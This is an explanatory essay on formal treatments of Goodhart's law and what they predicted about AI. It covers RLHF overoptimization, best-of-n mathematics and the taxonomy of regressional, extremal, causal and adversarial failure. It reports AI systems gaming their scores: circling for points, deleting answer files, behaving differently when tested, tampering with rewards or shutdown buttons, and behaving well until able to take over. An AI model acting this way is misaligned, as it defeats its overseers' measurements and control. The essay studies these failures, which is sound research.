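# Formal Versions of Goodhart's Law: What They Predicted About AI Systems and What Advice They Gave

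## Proxies, optimization and results that do not depend on capability

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it to guide their decisions. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, and has since been applied beyond monetary policy to public services, universities and machine learning. It matters for artificial intelligence because engineers train and select AI systems by numerical scores, which are almost always proxies for what the designers want.

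Between 2006 and 2020, several authors turned parts of Goodhart's Law into definitions, models and theorems. This work mentions no particular AI system, so anyone could have known it before capable language models existed. Did it predict how those models would go wrong, and did anyone use its advice? The answers bear on how far research on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) can progress before the systems it is for exist.

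### The 1975 remark and the later saying

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, partly because of the oil shock and the property boom. *Goodhart’s law* (2018), a first-person account of the law's origin reposted on a blog, reports that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The account calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

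*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives the example of wedding rings, whose sales in April predict weddings in June and, less reliably, births a year or so later. If a government restricted ring sales to reduce births, couples would marry without rings or have children without marrying, and the correlation would disappear. This would happen without anyone cheating, because the correlation depended on customs that held while the statisticians collected their data, and the policy changed what people did.

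Two decades later, writers on accountability restated the law. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, wrote that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, following him in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities, wrote the version most people know: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

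Goodhart's claim is about the relationship between two quantities when somebody tries to control one in order to move the other, while Strathern's is about whether a single measure is fit for judging performance. Goodhart also hedged his claim with "will tend to", which Strathern did not. Neither specified how much pressure it takes for a measure to fail, or what then happens to the thing people cared about in the first place. A central bank can lose its best predictor of inflation without inflation getting any worse. For AI, the effect on the original goal is the more pressing question, because a designer can live with an uninformative score more easily than with a system that gets worse as its score improves.

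### True goal, proxy and optimization pressure

The standard example of a target gone wrong is a 1950s Soviet cartoon in which a nail factory meets its annual target, set in tons, by making one enormous nail. Hood and Piotrowska call the cartoon famous "if perhaps apocryphal" in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*.

The planners wanted usable nails, which is the true goal, V. They measured tons, which is the proxy, U, that the factory optimizes in place of V. If both are on a common scale, the error is X = U − V. The error is small for an ordinary factory, because a plant that makes more tons of ordinary nails also makes more nails. For the giant nail, the error is nearly all of U because the nail is almost useless.

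Optimization pressure is how strongly someone selects outcomes for a high value of the proxy. A planner who judges nail production by weight will probably get a well-run factory if he picks the heaviest output from three proposals by experienced foremen. If he uses the same proxy but searches every physically possible way of turning steel into "nails", he will get a single giant nail.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) starts with a set of possible states of a system, a goal that assigns each state a number, and a proxy that assigns each state another number. The optimizer cannot see the goal, so it keeps only the states whose proxy value reaches some threshold c. Raising c increases the optimization pressure. The paper defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy under optimization. The set-up does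 not specify whether the optimizer is a ministry, a breeding programme or a neural network. Within it, the paper distinguishes four mechanisms (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial).

### How a language model comes to have a proxy

Much of the later evidence comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for making language models more helpful. RLHF starts with a model that has been trained on a large amount of text and has then, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, learned the question-and-answer format by imitating selected examples. Researchers call any system that chooses outputs a policy, and the model at this stage is the base policy.

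First, the model generates two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. People find this easier than scoring answers out of ten, but large sets of good comparisons are still slow and expensive to collect, as the survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes.

Next, engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, r. The standard formula, set out in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), gives the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 as σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the scores are equal, answer 1 has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that to about 73%, and a three-point lead to about 95%. Only the difference between scores matters,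 so adding ten to every answer's score doesn't change the predictions.

The last step is optimization. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make answers with high reward-model scores more probable and answers with low scores less probable. In the simplest version, no person looks at these new answers. The reward model scores them, and its score is the proxy U.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, distinguish the mismatch between the reward model and the human labels from the mismatch between those labels and what the labellers intended. The second can occur when a labeller picks an answer that only appears to be what they wanted. Predicting the labels more accurately reduces only the first mismatch.

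### Best-of-n sampling and KL divergence

Best-of-n sampling is a much simpler way to optimize against a reward model. It leaves the language model unchanged, has it generate n answers to a prompt, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n means more optimization pressure, and n = 1 means none.

To compare amounts of optimization, researchers measure how far the resulting behaviour has moved from the base policy, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence is the average of log(p/q) over the answers that the optimized policy produces, where p is an answer's probability under the optimized policy and q is its probability under the base policy. With the natural logarithm, the units are called nats. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. A policy that discards half of the base policy's answers and doubles the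 probability of each of the rest has a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

For best-of-n the standard formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The derivation starts by ranking all possible answers by proxy score and giving each one its percentile u, between 0 and 1. Under the base policy, every percentile is equally likely. Picking the best of n multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile u by n·u^(n−1). With n = 10, the top answer becomes ten times as likely and the median answer about fifty times less likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the selected answers, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That last average is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

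The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the base policy is about 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and about 10 nats at n = 60,000. Sixty times as many samples therefore add only about four nats, so moving far from the base policy with best-of-n takes a very large number of samples.

The derivation assumes that no two answers tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives a case where this assumption fails badly. The base policy has two possible answers, each with probability one half. Best-of-n returns the worse answer only if all n samples are that answer, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. As n increases, the formula grows without limit, but the true divergence never exceeds log 2. It is safer to treat the formula as an upper bound, as *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) does.

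A second caution is that KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from its starting point, not whether V has risen or fallen. A policy can drift a long way in directions unrelated to the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same improvement, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare methods.

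### Overoptimization and reward hacking

Overoptimization is the regime in which the proxy score U still rises while the true goal V falls. If U rises quickly and V rises slowly, the proxy overstates the improvement, but more optimization still helps. Detecting overoptimization requires measuring V separately from U. This is expensive with human judges, so experimenters often use a larger reward model in place of the true goal.

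Gao and colleagues describe how this might happen. If longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. Some optimization for length then improves the answers, but more of it produces padding. The researchers also report seeing optimized models give very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

Reward hacking is a wider term for getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend. The score can come from any source, such as a learned reward model, a suite of software tests or the points counter in a video game. Gao and colleagues treat overoptimization of reward models as a special case of reward hacking. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers reward hacking, overoptimization and Goodhart's law together in one section of its chapter on RLHF.

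The grouping is reasonable for teaching, but it hides a difference that affects how to read the evidence. A reward model is a statistical estimate, with errors across everything it scores. A test suite shows correctly whether the tests passed, without estimating anything, but passing them was never quite what the designer wanted. The nail factory is like the test suite because its scales weighed the nail accurately. A theorem about selection on noisy estimates may describe the reward model well but barely apply to the factory, so a correct forecast of overoptimization is not necessarily a forecast of reward hacking in general.

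### Three senses of "independent of capability"

A result is capability-independent if its statement and proof assume nothing about how capable the optimizing system is. The best-of-n formula is an example. Gao and colleagues fitted their curves to measurements on GPT-3-family models, with policies of only two sizes, so the curves are not capability-independent. The larger policy did not overoptimize more, but the paper warns that its models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately and that the curves may break down for models that can.

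Theory appeals to alignment researchers because the systems that worry people most do not exist yet, and experiments on present ones may not carry over to them. If some results hold regardless of a system's capability, researchers can establish them before those systems are built. But a result general enough to cover every possible optimizer may be too general to help with any actual one.

"Independent of capability" can mean that capability does not appear in the proof, that the result is true of systems at every level of capability, or that it is useful at every level. Much of the disagreement here comes from confusing these three meanings. A small model in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) shows how they differ. Suppose a lender fits a scoring formula to historical data that nobody has manipulated, then publishes it. Future applicants can alter their data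 to raise their scores, at a cost. In the simplest case, where one item of data has weight β in the formula and altering it by an amount a costs (c/2)·a², the applicant's best choice is a = β/c, which inflates the score by β²/c. A lender who knows c can subtract this amount from everybody's score to make the predictions accurate again.

The proof does not mention capability. It needs only the number c, and it holds for any positive value of it.

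The theorem holds for applicants at every level of skill, provided that they do nothing except alter the listed items at the stated price. It does not cover an applicant who can break into the lender's computer and type in a score. Very capable systems are the most likely to have options that the modeller did not list, so a result whose proof does not mention capability can still stop applying as capability grows.

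It is harder for a result to stay useful at every level of capability than to stay true. A low c can represent high skill, since a skilled applicant can alter the record with little effort. As c approaches zero, the inflation β²/c grows without limit, and the correction depends more and more on knowing c precisely. If the lender believes c is twice its true value, the correction removes only half of the inflation. The theorem stays true as c falls, but its advice gets steadily worse. Other results are true at every level of capability but never useful, such as the remark that a proxy identical to the true goal is safe to optimize.

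### Four questions for each result

A model predicted a failure only if its claim was stated before the failure was observed. This matters because people had been collecting stories of machines that exploited their scores long before most of the theorems appeared. A model that reproduces a known failure may still explain it very well.

Goodhart's own sentence is hard to refute, because "will tend to" allows for any regularity that survives. The claim that some proxy will eventually diverge from its goal under enough pressure is no easier to refute, because any case where nothing has gone wrong yet can be put down to too little pressure. Claims that specify a quantity, a shape or a condition could more easily turn out to be wrong. Gao and colleagues made such a claim when they settled on a curve using data up to n = 1,000 and only then sampled up to n = 60,000.

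The story of the nail factory already shows that targets can backfire, so a theorem that proves only this adds rigour but little new information. A theorem adds to such examples if it gives the size of the effect, identifies cases where optimizing the proxy is harmless, or points to a remedy that the stories do not suggest. Hennessy and Goodhart's model meets this standard because the correction β²/c could not be derived from an anecdote.

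A citation is weak evidence that anyone acted on the advice, and so is a practice that matches it, because engineers often reach the same precaution by trial and error. The first-person account in *Goodhart's law* includes a possible example from the law's own history. It repeats a quip attributed to Bouey, then head of Canada's central bank, that he and his colleagues had not abandoned their money-supply targets; the targets had abandoned them. If that is accurate, the bank dropped its targets because they failed, and would have done so even if Goodhart had never made his remark in Sydney.

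## Reward hacking on record before the formal work

By the end of 2017, researchers had been reporting machines that exploited the way they were scored for more than twenty years. Anyone who had read those reports could have guessed that more capable systems would do the same. A theorem therefore deserves credit for a prediction only where the prediction goes beyond those examples.

### Creatures that fell over and a bicycle that went in circles

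Sims (1994), in *Evolving Virtual Creatures*, evolved simulated animals made of connected blocks. His program scored each design, copied the best ones with random changes, and repeated this over many generations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who run evolution on computers, describes his attempt to evolve walking. He scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Instead of walking, the population evolved tall, rigid bodies that toppled over, and some finished with a somersault that carried them further.

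A uniform tower of height h that topples about its base moves its centre sideways by h/2, an average speed of h/20 over ten seconds, so doubling the height doubles the score. A taller body is also much easier to reach by chance than a working set of legs. The remedy was to let each creature fall and settle before scoring began.

Other creatures exploited errors in the simulated physics. Some swam impossibly fast by twitching small body parts, because the simulator's motion calculations built up errors at high speed that gave the creatures extra energy. Sims wrote in 1994 that any bugs in the simulation "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures", a general prediction of reward hacking that he made without any theory.

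Changing the score did not always stop the reward hacking. A later researcher, Krcah, bred creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Long poles with a heavy head evolved, which kicked off, fell head first and swung their feet into the air. Lehman and colleagues report that this movement, which was not a jump, improved the jumping score almost tenfold.

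Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. To speed up learning, they added intermediate rewards, a practice called reward shaping. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

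Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), reduce the problem to a short row of positions with 100 points at the far end. Every step costs one point, and every step towards the goal earns a bonus of three. One step forward and one step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so an agent that goes back and forth for long enough earns more than one that goes straight to the goal.

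Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found an exact remedy, a form of bonus that provably never changes which policies are optimal. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might measure closeness to the goal. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is then γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts future rewards. With no discounting (γ = 1), the bonuses around any closed loop add up to zero. In the slides' example, a step back now loses the three points that the step forward gained, so a round trip loses two points overall, as it did without the bonus. Any other kind of bonus can change which policies are optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

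This result predates the work on Goodhart's law examined in later sections, and its proof assumes nothing about how capable the agent is. It was meant to explain "bugs" that were already well known, so it predicted no failures, but it supplied a remedy that nobody could have worked out from the bicycle story. The guarantee doesn't help if the original reward is itself a poor proxy for V, because the best policy with the bonus is then just as bad as the best policy without it.

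### The boat, the hand and the fooled classifier

Seventeen years after that theorem, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described an agent trained on CoastRunners, a racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more than human players on average.

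Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, treat the boat's behavior as a failure of reward shaping, because the targets along the track changed which strategy was best. On that reading, the 1999 theorem suggests rewarding the finish and making the bonuses cancel around a loop. OpenAI instead proposed imitating human players, using human feedback and transferring knowledge from similar games. The team had taken its score from the game and had not designed its own bonus. Still, this is an early case in which the discussion of a failure left out a proven remedy that seems to fit it.

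OpenAI's post suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained agents on human feedback in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. In one task, a simulated hand had to grasp a ball while a person judged its attempts through a camera. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the agent learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to grasp it. Even a reward model that predicted the person's judgements perfectly would have rewarded this behaviour. Gao and colleagues later described this mismatch between labels and intentions.

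A learned score can also be wrong when no person has made a mistake. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) evolved images to raise an image classifier's confidence. The resulting images looked like static or abstract patterns to people, but the classifier labelled them as familiar objects with near certainty. Here U was the classifier's confidence, and V was whether the image showed the object. This is the early case closest to overoptimization of a reward model, because the search reached inputs unlike any in the training data, where the classifier's error was very large.

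A similar search, however, produced many images that people could recognize. Lehman and colleagues describe the Innovation Engine, an algorithm that also evolved images using a deep neural network's judgements. The researchers entered some of the images in a juried student exhibition at the University of Wyoming, which accepted about a third of submissions, and won an award. Optimizing against a learned model had thus produced nonsense in one project and prize-winning art in another, and the examples gave no rule for predicting which would happen.

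### How the collections were made

Lehman and colleagues sent a call to digital evolution mailing lists and received 90 submissions. They picked 32 anecdotes from these, covering work by over 50 researchers, for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Krakovna's list had around 60 examples by April 2020, which she and her colleagues had gathered from existing lists and other researchers' contributions. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) cites her list and mentions a reimplementation of the Go program AlphaGo that learned to pass forever.

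Such collections include cases that surprised someone and leave out runs where the robot learned to walk and its score rose as intended, so they cannot show how often optimizing a proxy goes wrong. Lehman and colleagues think a badly specified score is probably the most common way in which digital evolution surprises its practitioners, but that doesn't establish how often it happens across all experiments. The collections also miss many failures, because researchers usually fix the bug and carry on without publishing anything. Lehman and colleagues also warn about hindsight bias, as with the falling creatures, whose behavior looks inevitable once someone has written down h/20.

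The collections are much better evidence of variety. GenProg repairs faulty software by evolution and scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. Given a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order, it produced a version that always returned an empty list. In another experiment, the tests compared a candidate's output with files containing the right answers. One candidate deleted the files, after which every candidate received a perfect score.

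Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms, which were short self-copying computer programs, from evolving to reproduce faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and removed any that reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop reproducing when they received the test inputs, and kept reproducing quickly everywhere else. When he made the test inputs match the normal ones, the organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped them up only some of the time, at random, so some passed the test. He succeeded only when he tracked each lineage during the normal run. The organisms had no understanding of tests, so a system does not need to be sophisticated to behave well only when tested.

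Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, observe that most recorded examples are benign and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. That is fair, though these systems ran mostly in games and simulators, where they could do little damage. Some designers also gave up on fixing the objective. William Punch and a group of physicists used a program to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected their energy model, the program found an arrangement that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

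### Warnings from 1960 to 2016

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that if people start a machine they cannot effectively interrupt, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI's way of pursuing its goal could change as it became more capable. An AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy might at first be helpful, and later, once it was able, put electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Its good behaviour while weaker would then be poor evidence of how it would behave when stronger.

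*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) brought the subject closer to ordinary machine learning, six months before the post about the boat. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes. The paper lists six sources of reward hacking, including Goodhart's law. A robot that cleans well may normally use more bleach, but if it is rewarded for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain.

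Two of the other sources of reward hacking amount to forecasts. Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and environments grew more complex, because an agent with more strategies is more likely to have a workable hack among them, just as longer programs have more bugs. They also thought neural networks would probably have to learn the rewards for abstract goals, and adversarial examples (inputs built to mislead a network) can fool these networks. OpenAI repeated the point that December, warning that a learned reward could contain "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no sensible goal. This warning described in outline the overoptimization of reward models, whose curves Gao and colleagues measured six years later.

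### What the examples alone supported

By November 2017 researchers could produce the failure on purpose. Some of the small test environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) gave the agent a visible reward but judged it by a separate performance function, so the experimenters had both U and V. Two standard reinforcement learning agents learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the performance function. The paper calls this result "to be expected", since neither agent had a mechanism for handling the problem.

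Someone who knew only these cases and warnings would have correctly predicted some behavior of capable language models. They would have expected a model rewarded for passing tests to sometimes pass them without doing the task, as GenProg had, and a model rewarded for human approval to sometimes win it by misleading people, as the simulated hand had. They would also have expected more of this as systems improved, because a very good algorithm can find intricate loopholes that a poorer one would miss, as Krakovna and colleagues later pointed out. Reasoning models and agents did hack their rewards in 2025 and 2026. The theorists also knew of the earlier cases. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a later theoretical paper, opens by calling such outcomes "well known" and gives the boat as its first example.

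The same person could not have said when the failure would begin. Most of the reports describe behaviour at the end of training and include little about earlier behaviour. OpenAI's post gives the boat's final score relative to human players, but not how often the boat finished the race as training went on. It might have learned to race and later switched to circling, or it might have circled from early on. Stopping training early would help only in the first case.

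That person also could not have said how the damage would grow. Bostrom's electrode example suggests a sudden change once a new strategy becomes available, while the comparison with software bugs suggests a steadily rising chance that some hack exists. Under either account, V might level off, decline slowly or collapse. The gridworld experiments measured both U and V, but a few small test environments could not show which of these outcomes to expect elsewhere.

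The successful remedies came after someone had watched the failure and worked out its cause. Sims's creatures needed time to settle, and the bicycle needed a bonus that cancelled out around a loop. Amodei and colleagues offered ten general approaches, which they called preliminary. They matched some to particular sources of reward hacking, left others as general suggestions, and acknowledged gaps. Capping the reward would block strategies that rely on rare, very large rewards, but it would not stop the robot from shutting its eyes. Combining several rewards fails if one trick raises them all. A designer with a new proxy and no failures to study would have had little basis for choosing among the approaches.

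## The four-part taxonomy of 2017 and 2018

On 30 December 2017 Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *Goodhart Taxonomy* on the online forum LessWrong. He argued that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms, and gave a small abstract model, examples and advice for each. The advice was meant for a proxy that had not failed yet, unlike the remedies in the earlier anecdotes. In 2018 Manheim and Garrabrant turned the post into a more formal paper and divided the mechanisms further.

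### Choosing by a noisy score

Regressional failure requires only an imprecise proxy. In the model U = V + X, the proxy U is the true value V plus random noise X. An option can score high on U because V is high or because it happens to have a high X. The top options usually have some of both, so U overstates how good they are. For example, height helps in basketball, but Garrabrant noted that the best player of the day was 6 feet 3 inches tall and that a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably be worse.

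Garrabrant advised picking the option with the highest U anyway. Its score will overestimate V, but he expected that option to be better on average than one with a lower score. A designer who can choose among proxies should use the one that correlates most closely with V.

Estimating how good the winner is takes more work. Suppose an employer interviews a hundred applicants, and that ability and interview luck follow normal distributions with equal spread. An applicant who scores 20 points above average is then only about 10 points better than average. The employer can halve the lead if the two spreads are known. Otherwise, the employer can estimate the winner's ability with a separate test whose errors are independent of the interview's. Although this doesn't find a better applicant, it removes the exaggeration from the estimate. Machine learning researchers hold back some data for testing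 for the same reason.

Garrabrant considered regressional failure by far the most benign of the four types and the hardest to avoid, because it appears whenever the proxy differs from the goal.

### More samples, first better and then worse

Extremal failure occurs when the options with very high proxy values are unlike those where people observed the correlation. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play basketball. Garrabrant also mentions sugar, which was associated with good nutrition when it was scarce but makes people less healthy now that they can eat as much as they want.

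In his mathematical example, U and V are correlated and normally distributed, but only combinations inside a disc centred on zero are possible. Someone draws k options at random and keeps the one with the highest U, which is best-of-n sampling with k in place of n.

Suppose the disc has a radius of 4, and that before it cuts off the distribution, U and V each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. In the middle of the disc, V rises by an average of 0.8 for each extra unit of U. But V can't exceed √(16 − U²), a limit that falls as U rises. The line V = 0.8U reaches this limit at U = 4/√1.64, or about 3.1. Beyond that point V must be below the line, and at U = 4 it can only be zero. The average V peaks slightly earlier, near U = 2.9, because the limit already excludes the options with the highest V.

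The approximate results for different numbers of samples are:

| Options drawn (k) | Typical highest U | Average V at that U |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| 100,000 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 million | 3.7 | 1.2 |

Ten million samples therefore give about the same V as ten. (The post contains a small slip here. It describes the disc by the condition U² + V² < n and then puts the end point at U = n, when the condition makes it √n. The argument is unaffected.)

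Garrabrant's example, published nearly five years before Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization of reward models, describes best-of-n selection that first helps and then harms. Unlike most of the earlier anecdotes, it describes what happens as selection increases. It implies that a designer should measure V at several levels of selection, because a good result at k = 100 does not guarantee a good one at k = 100,000. The danger is easy to miss because the disc excludes only about 0.3% of the original normal distribution. A designer who checked a few hundred ordinary options would find a strong correlation and hardly any sign of an edge.

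This result depends on Garrabrant's choice of a disc. If the possible options filled a square with sides at ±4 instead, the average V would keep rising with more selection, reaching about 3.1 at U = 4. The example shows that selection can eventually do harm despite a good correlation, but not that harm is likely. The harm is also mild, because unlimited selection returns V to zero, the average for an option drawn at random. This erases all of the gains but leaves things no worse than they were at the start.

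For extremal failure, Garrabrant recommended choosing an option with a high proxy value, but not so high that it leads far from the conditions in which people learned the proxy. He suggested doing this through quantilization, which picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution, or regularization, which penalizes extreme solutions. In the disc, picking at random from the top 1% by U gives an average V of just under 2, close to the best average available, and drawing more samples does not reduce it. Picking from the top millionth would give up much of that gain. The advice works only if the designer has some idea of where the edge is, and the post gives no method for finding it.

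Manheim and Garrabrant split extremal failure into two subtypes, which lead to different expectations. In model insufficiency, the same relationship holds everywhere, but the proxy oversimplifies it. Suppose V = x − x³/100, and a designer who has seen only values of x between 0 and 1 adopts the proxy U = x, which is off by at most 0.01 in that range. As x increases, V rises to about 3.8 near x = 5.8, then falls to zero at x = 10. The decline is smooth, and more data or a more flexible model could have revealed the missing term.

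In a change of regime, the relationship itself changes beyond some threshold. The paper's example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. V can drop suddenly when selection crosses the threshold, and even a model that perfectly fits the data from below the threshold would not predict the drop.

### Acting on the score itself

Causal failure happens when somebody raises the proxy U in a way that does not affect the goal V. This can happen when U and V are correlated in observed data only because V causes U, or because something else causes both. Garrabrant's example is a person who wants to be taller, notices that tall people are good at basketball, and starts practising basketball.

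He advised using statistical methods to work out the causal structure, and checking that the proxy causes the goal before acting on the proxy. Alternatively, a designer can choose among existing options by their proxy scores without changing those scores. His example of a safe case was choosing between algorithms by their results on test inputs, since the choice does not affect how well an algorithm performs.

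One evolved program in Lehman and colleagues' collection deleted the answer files, which is an awkward case for this reasoning. Choosing the program did not change it, consistent with Garrabrant's argument, but the program had interfered with the test used to choose it. Choosing instead of intervening is therefore safe only when the options cannot interfere with the measurement.

Garrabrant wrote that he could not think of a good AI example of causal failure. He believed that most AI systems did not act in environments where it would be a problem, and that the rest could easily avoid it. The deleted files are arguably an example. The 2018 paper calls this kind of failure metric manipulation, in which someone sets the proxy directly and changes nothing else, like a teacher who alters grades.

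In *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, Krakovna and Kumar (2019) applied the causal type to AI systems that tamper with their own reward. This gave the type a clear use in AI that its inventor had not seen. In a small test environment called Rocks & Diamonds, the designer wants an agent to deliver diamonds to a goal area. The agent can instead change the reward function so that it rewards rocks, which raises U and leaves the number of diamonds unchanged. Krakovna and Kumar classify tampering with human feedback data, the agent's observations or a shutdown button as the same type of failure. Their suggested remedies change what the reward depends on, so that the agent gains nothing by tampering.

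Manheim and Garrabrant also pointed out that causal failure can occur even when nobody is mistaken about the data. A planner may have an accurate model of wind speed, but if he uses it to build many windmills in one area, the windmills change the wind. In another example, a teacher raises students' scores on two tests by training general test-taking skills. The scores then become less closely correlated, but the students may be no worse off, so a correlation can collapse without any harm to V.

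### Opponents and incentives

Adversarial failure involves another agent with its own goal, W. If the agent knows that someone is selecting for U, it has a reason to make high values of U coincide with high values of W, and high values of U then stop coinciding with high values of V. For example, aspiring basketball professionals might lie about their height. Garrabrant thought this was the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law.

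He also used it to restate Bostrom's worry about an AI that behaves well only while it is weak. The designers want the AI to always do what they wish (V), but they can check only that it does so in training (U), when it lacks the power to take over. An AI with other aims can do perfectly well on U by behaving well until it has that power.

The 2018 paper includes a small model of how an agent could covertly exploit a selection process. The regulator's proxy is U = V + X, and the agent favours options for which W × X is high, where W is an option's value to the agent. These include options where W and X are both well above zero or both well below it. If W and X are symmetric around zero, the agent's favourites are on average no better for the agent than random options, so an auditor who compared averages before the selection would find nothing wrong. The regulator then keeps the options with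 a high U, most of which have a high X, and among the agent's favourites those are the ones with a high W.

The paper uses the term "cobra effects" for failures that the regulator's own incentives cause. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which British officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In the paper's model, the agent changes some cause of the proxy that the regulator left out, perhaps because it had never varied before. In the story, nobody had farmed cobras before the bounty, so a count of dead ones had been a reasonable sign of progress. This subtype makes the prediction more specific, because a designer can look for possible failures in whatever was constant when the proxy still worked. It also fits an AI trained on a reward better than the picture of a hostile outsider does, since the training itself gives the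 AI a reason to raise U.

Garrabrant had little advice about adversarial failure. Keeping the proxy secret might work against ordinary opponents, such as employees who don't know how their employer evaluates them, but he thought it unlikely to work against a superintelligent one. His other idea was to choose a proxy so simple, and optimize it so hard, that opponents can't add anything to the winning plan. If the proxy is to reach Mars as fast as possible, a plan that also builds a dangerous AI might lose to one that only builds the rocket. The winning plan would probably also involve acceleration that no passenger could survive, so extremal failure would replace adversarial failure. Garrabrant said that this was not a good plan and that "it is just all I have".

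Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, developed the advice for human organizations. Besides secrecy, he discusses randomizing the metric, using several metrics, and choosing the metric only after people have acted. He also recommends imagining in advance how people would game a proposed metric. Secrecy is harder to use in a school or a company, because people who don't know how their superiors judge them may stop trusting the process or regard it as unfair. Such distrust matters less in training an AI, where the practical difficulty is that the system can learn a great deal about a hidden score from being rewarded by it.

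### Objections to the categories

The post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that regressional failure is not an instance of Goodhart's law. If players' average ability keeps rising with height, even among very tall people, then height is as good a guide among them as among others. Height was an imperfect guide before anyone used it for selection, and selection has not made it worse. On this view, regressional failure is the obvious point that people cannot perfectly optimize something they measure imperfectly.

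A later theorem in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) helps to settle this. It covers a normally distributed goal and error, with the goal varying more than the error. As the threshold for U rises, the correlation between U and V among the remaining options falls towards zero, while the average V keeps increasing without limit. That loss of correlation is enough to meet Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of a Goodhart effect, so regressional failure does qualify. But the objection is right that nothing has gone wrong for the designer. The definition therefore includes cases in which the designer should want more optimization.

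*Some Comments* also objects that the adversarial category is too broad and is defined in different terms from the others. The regressional and extremal types are defined statistically, while the adversarial type is defined by agents and their goals. This makes it hard to show that the categories do not overlap, or that together they cover everything. The post eventually concedes that a mixture of definitions may be the best anyone can do.

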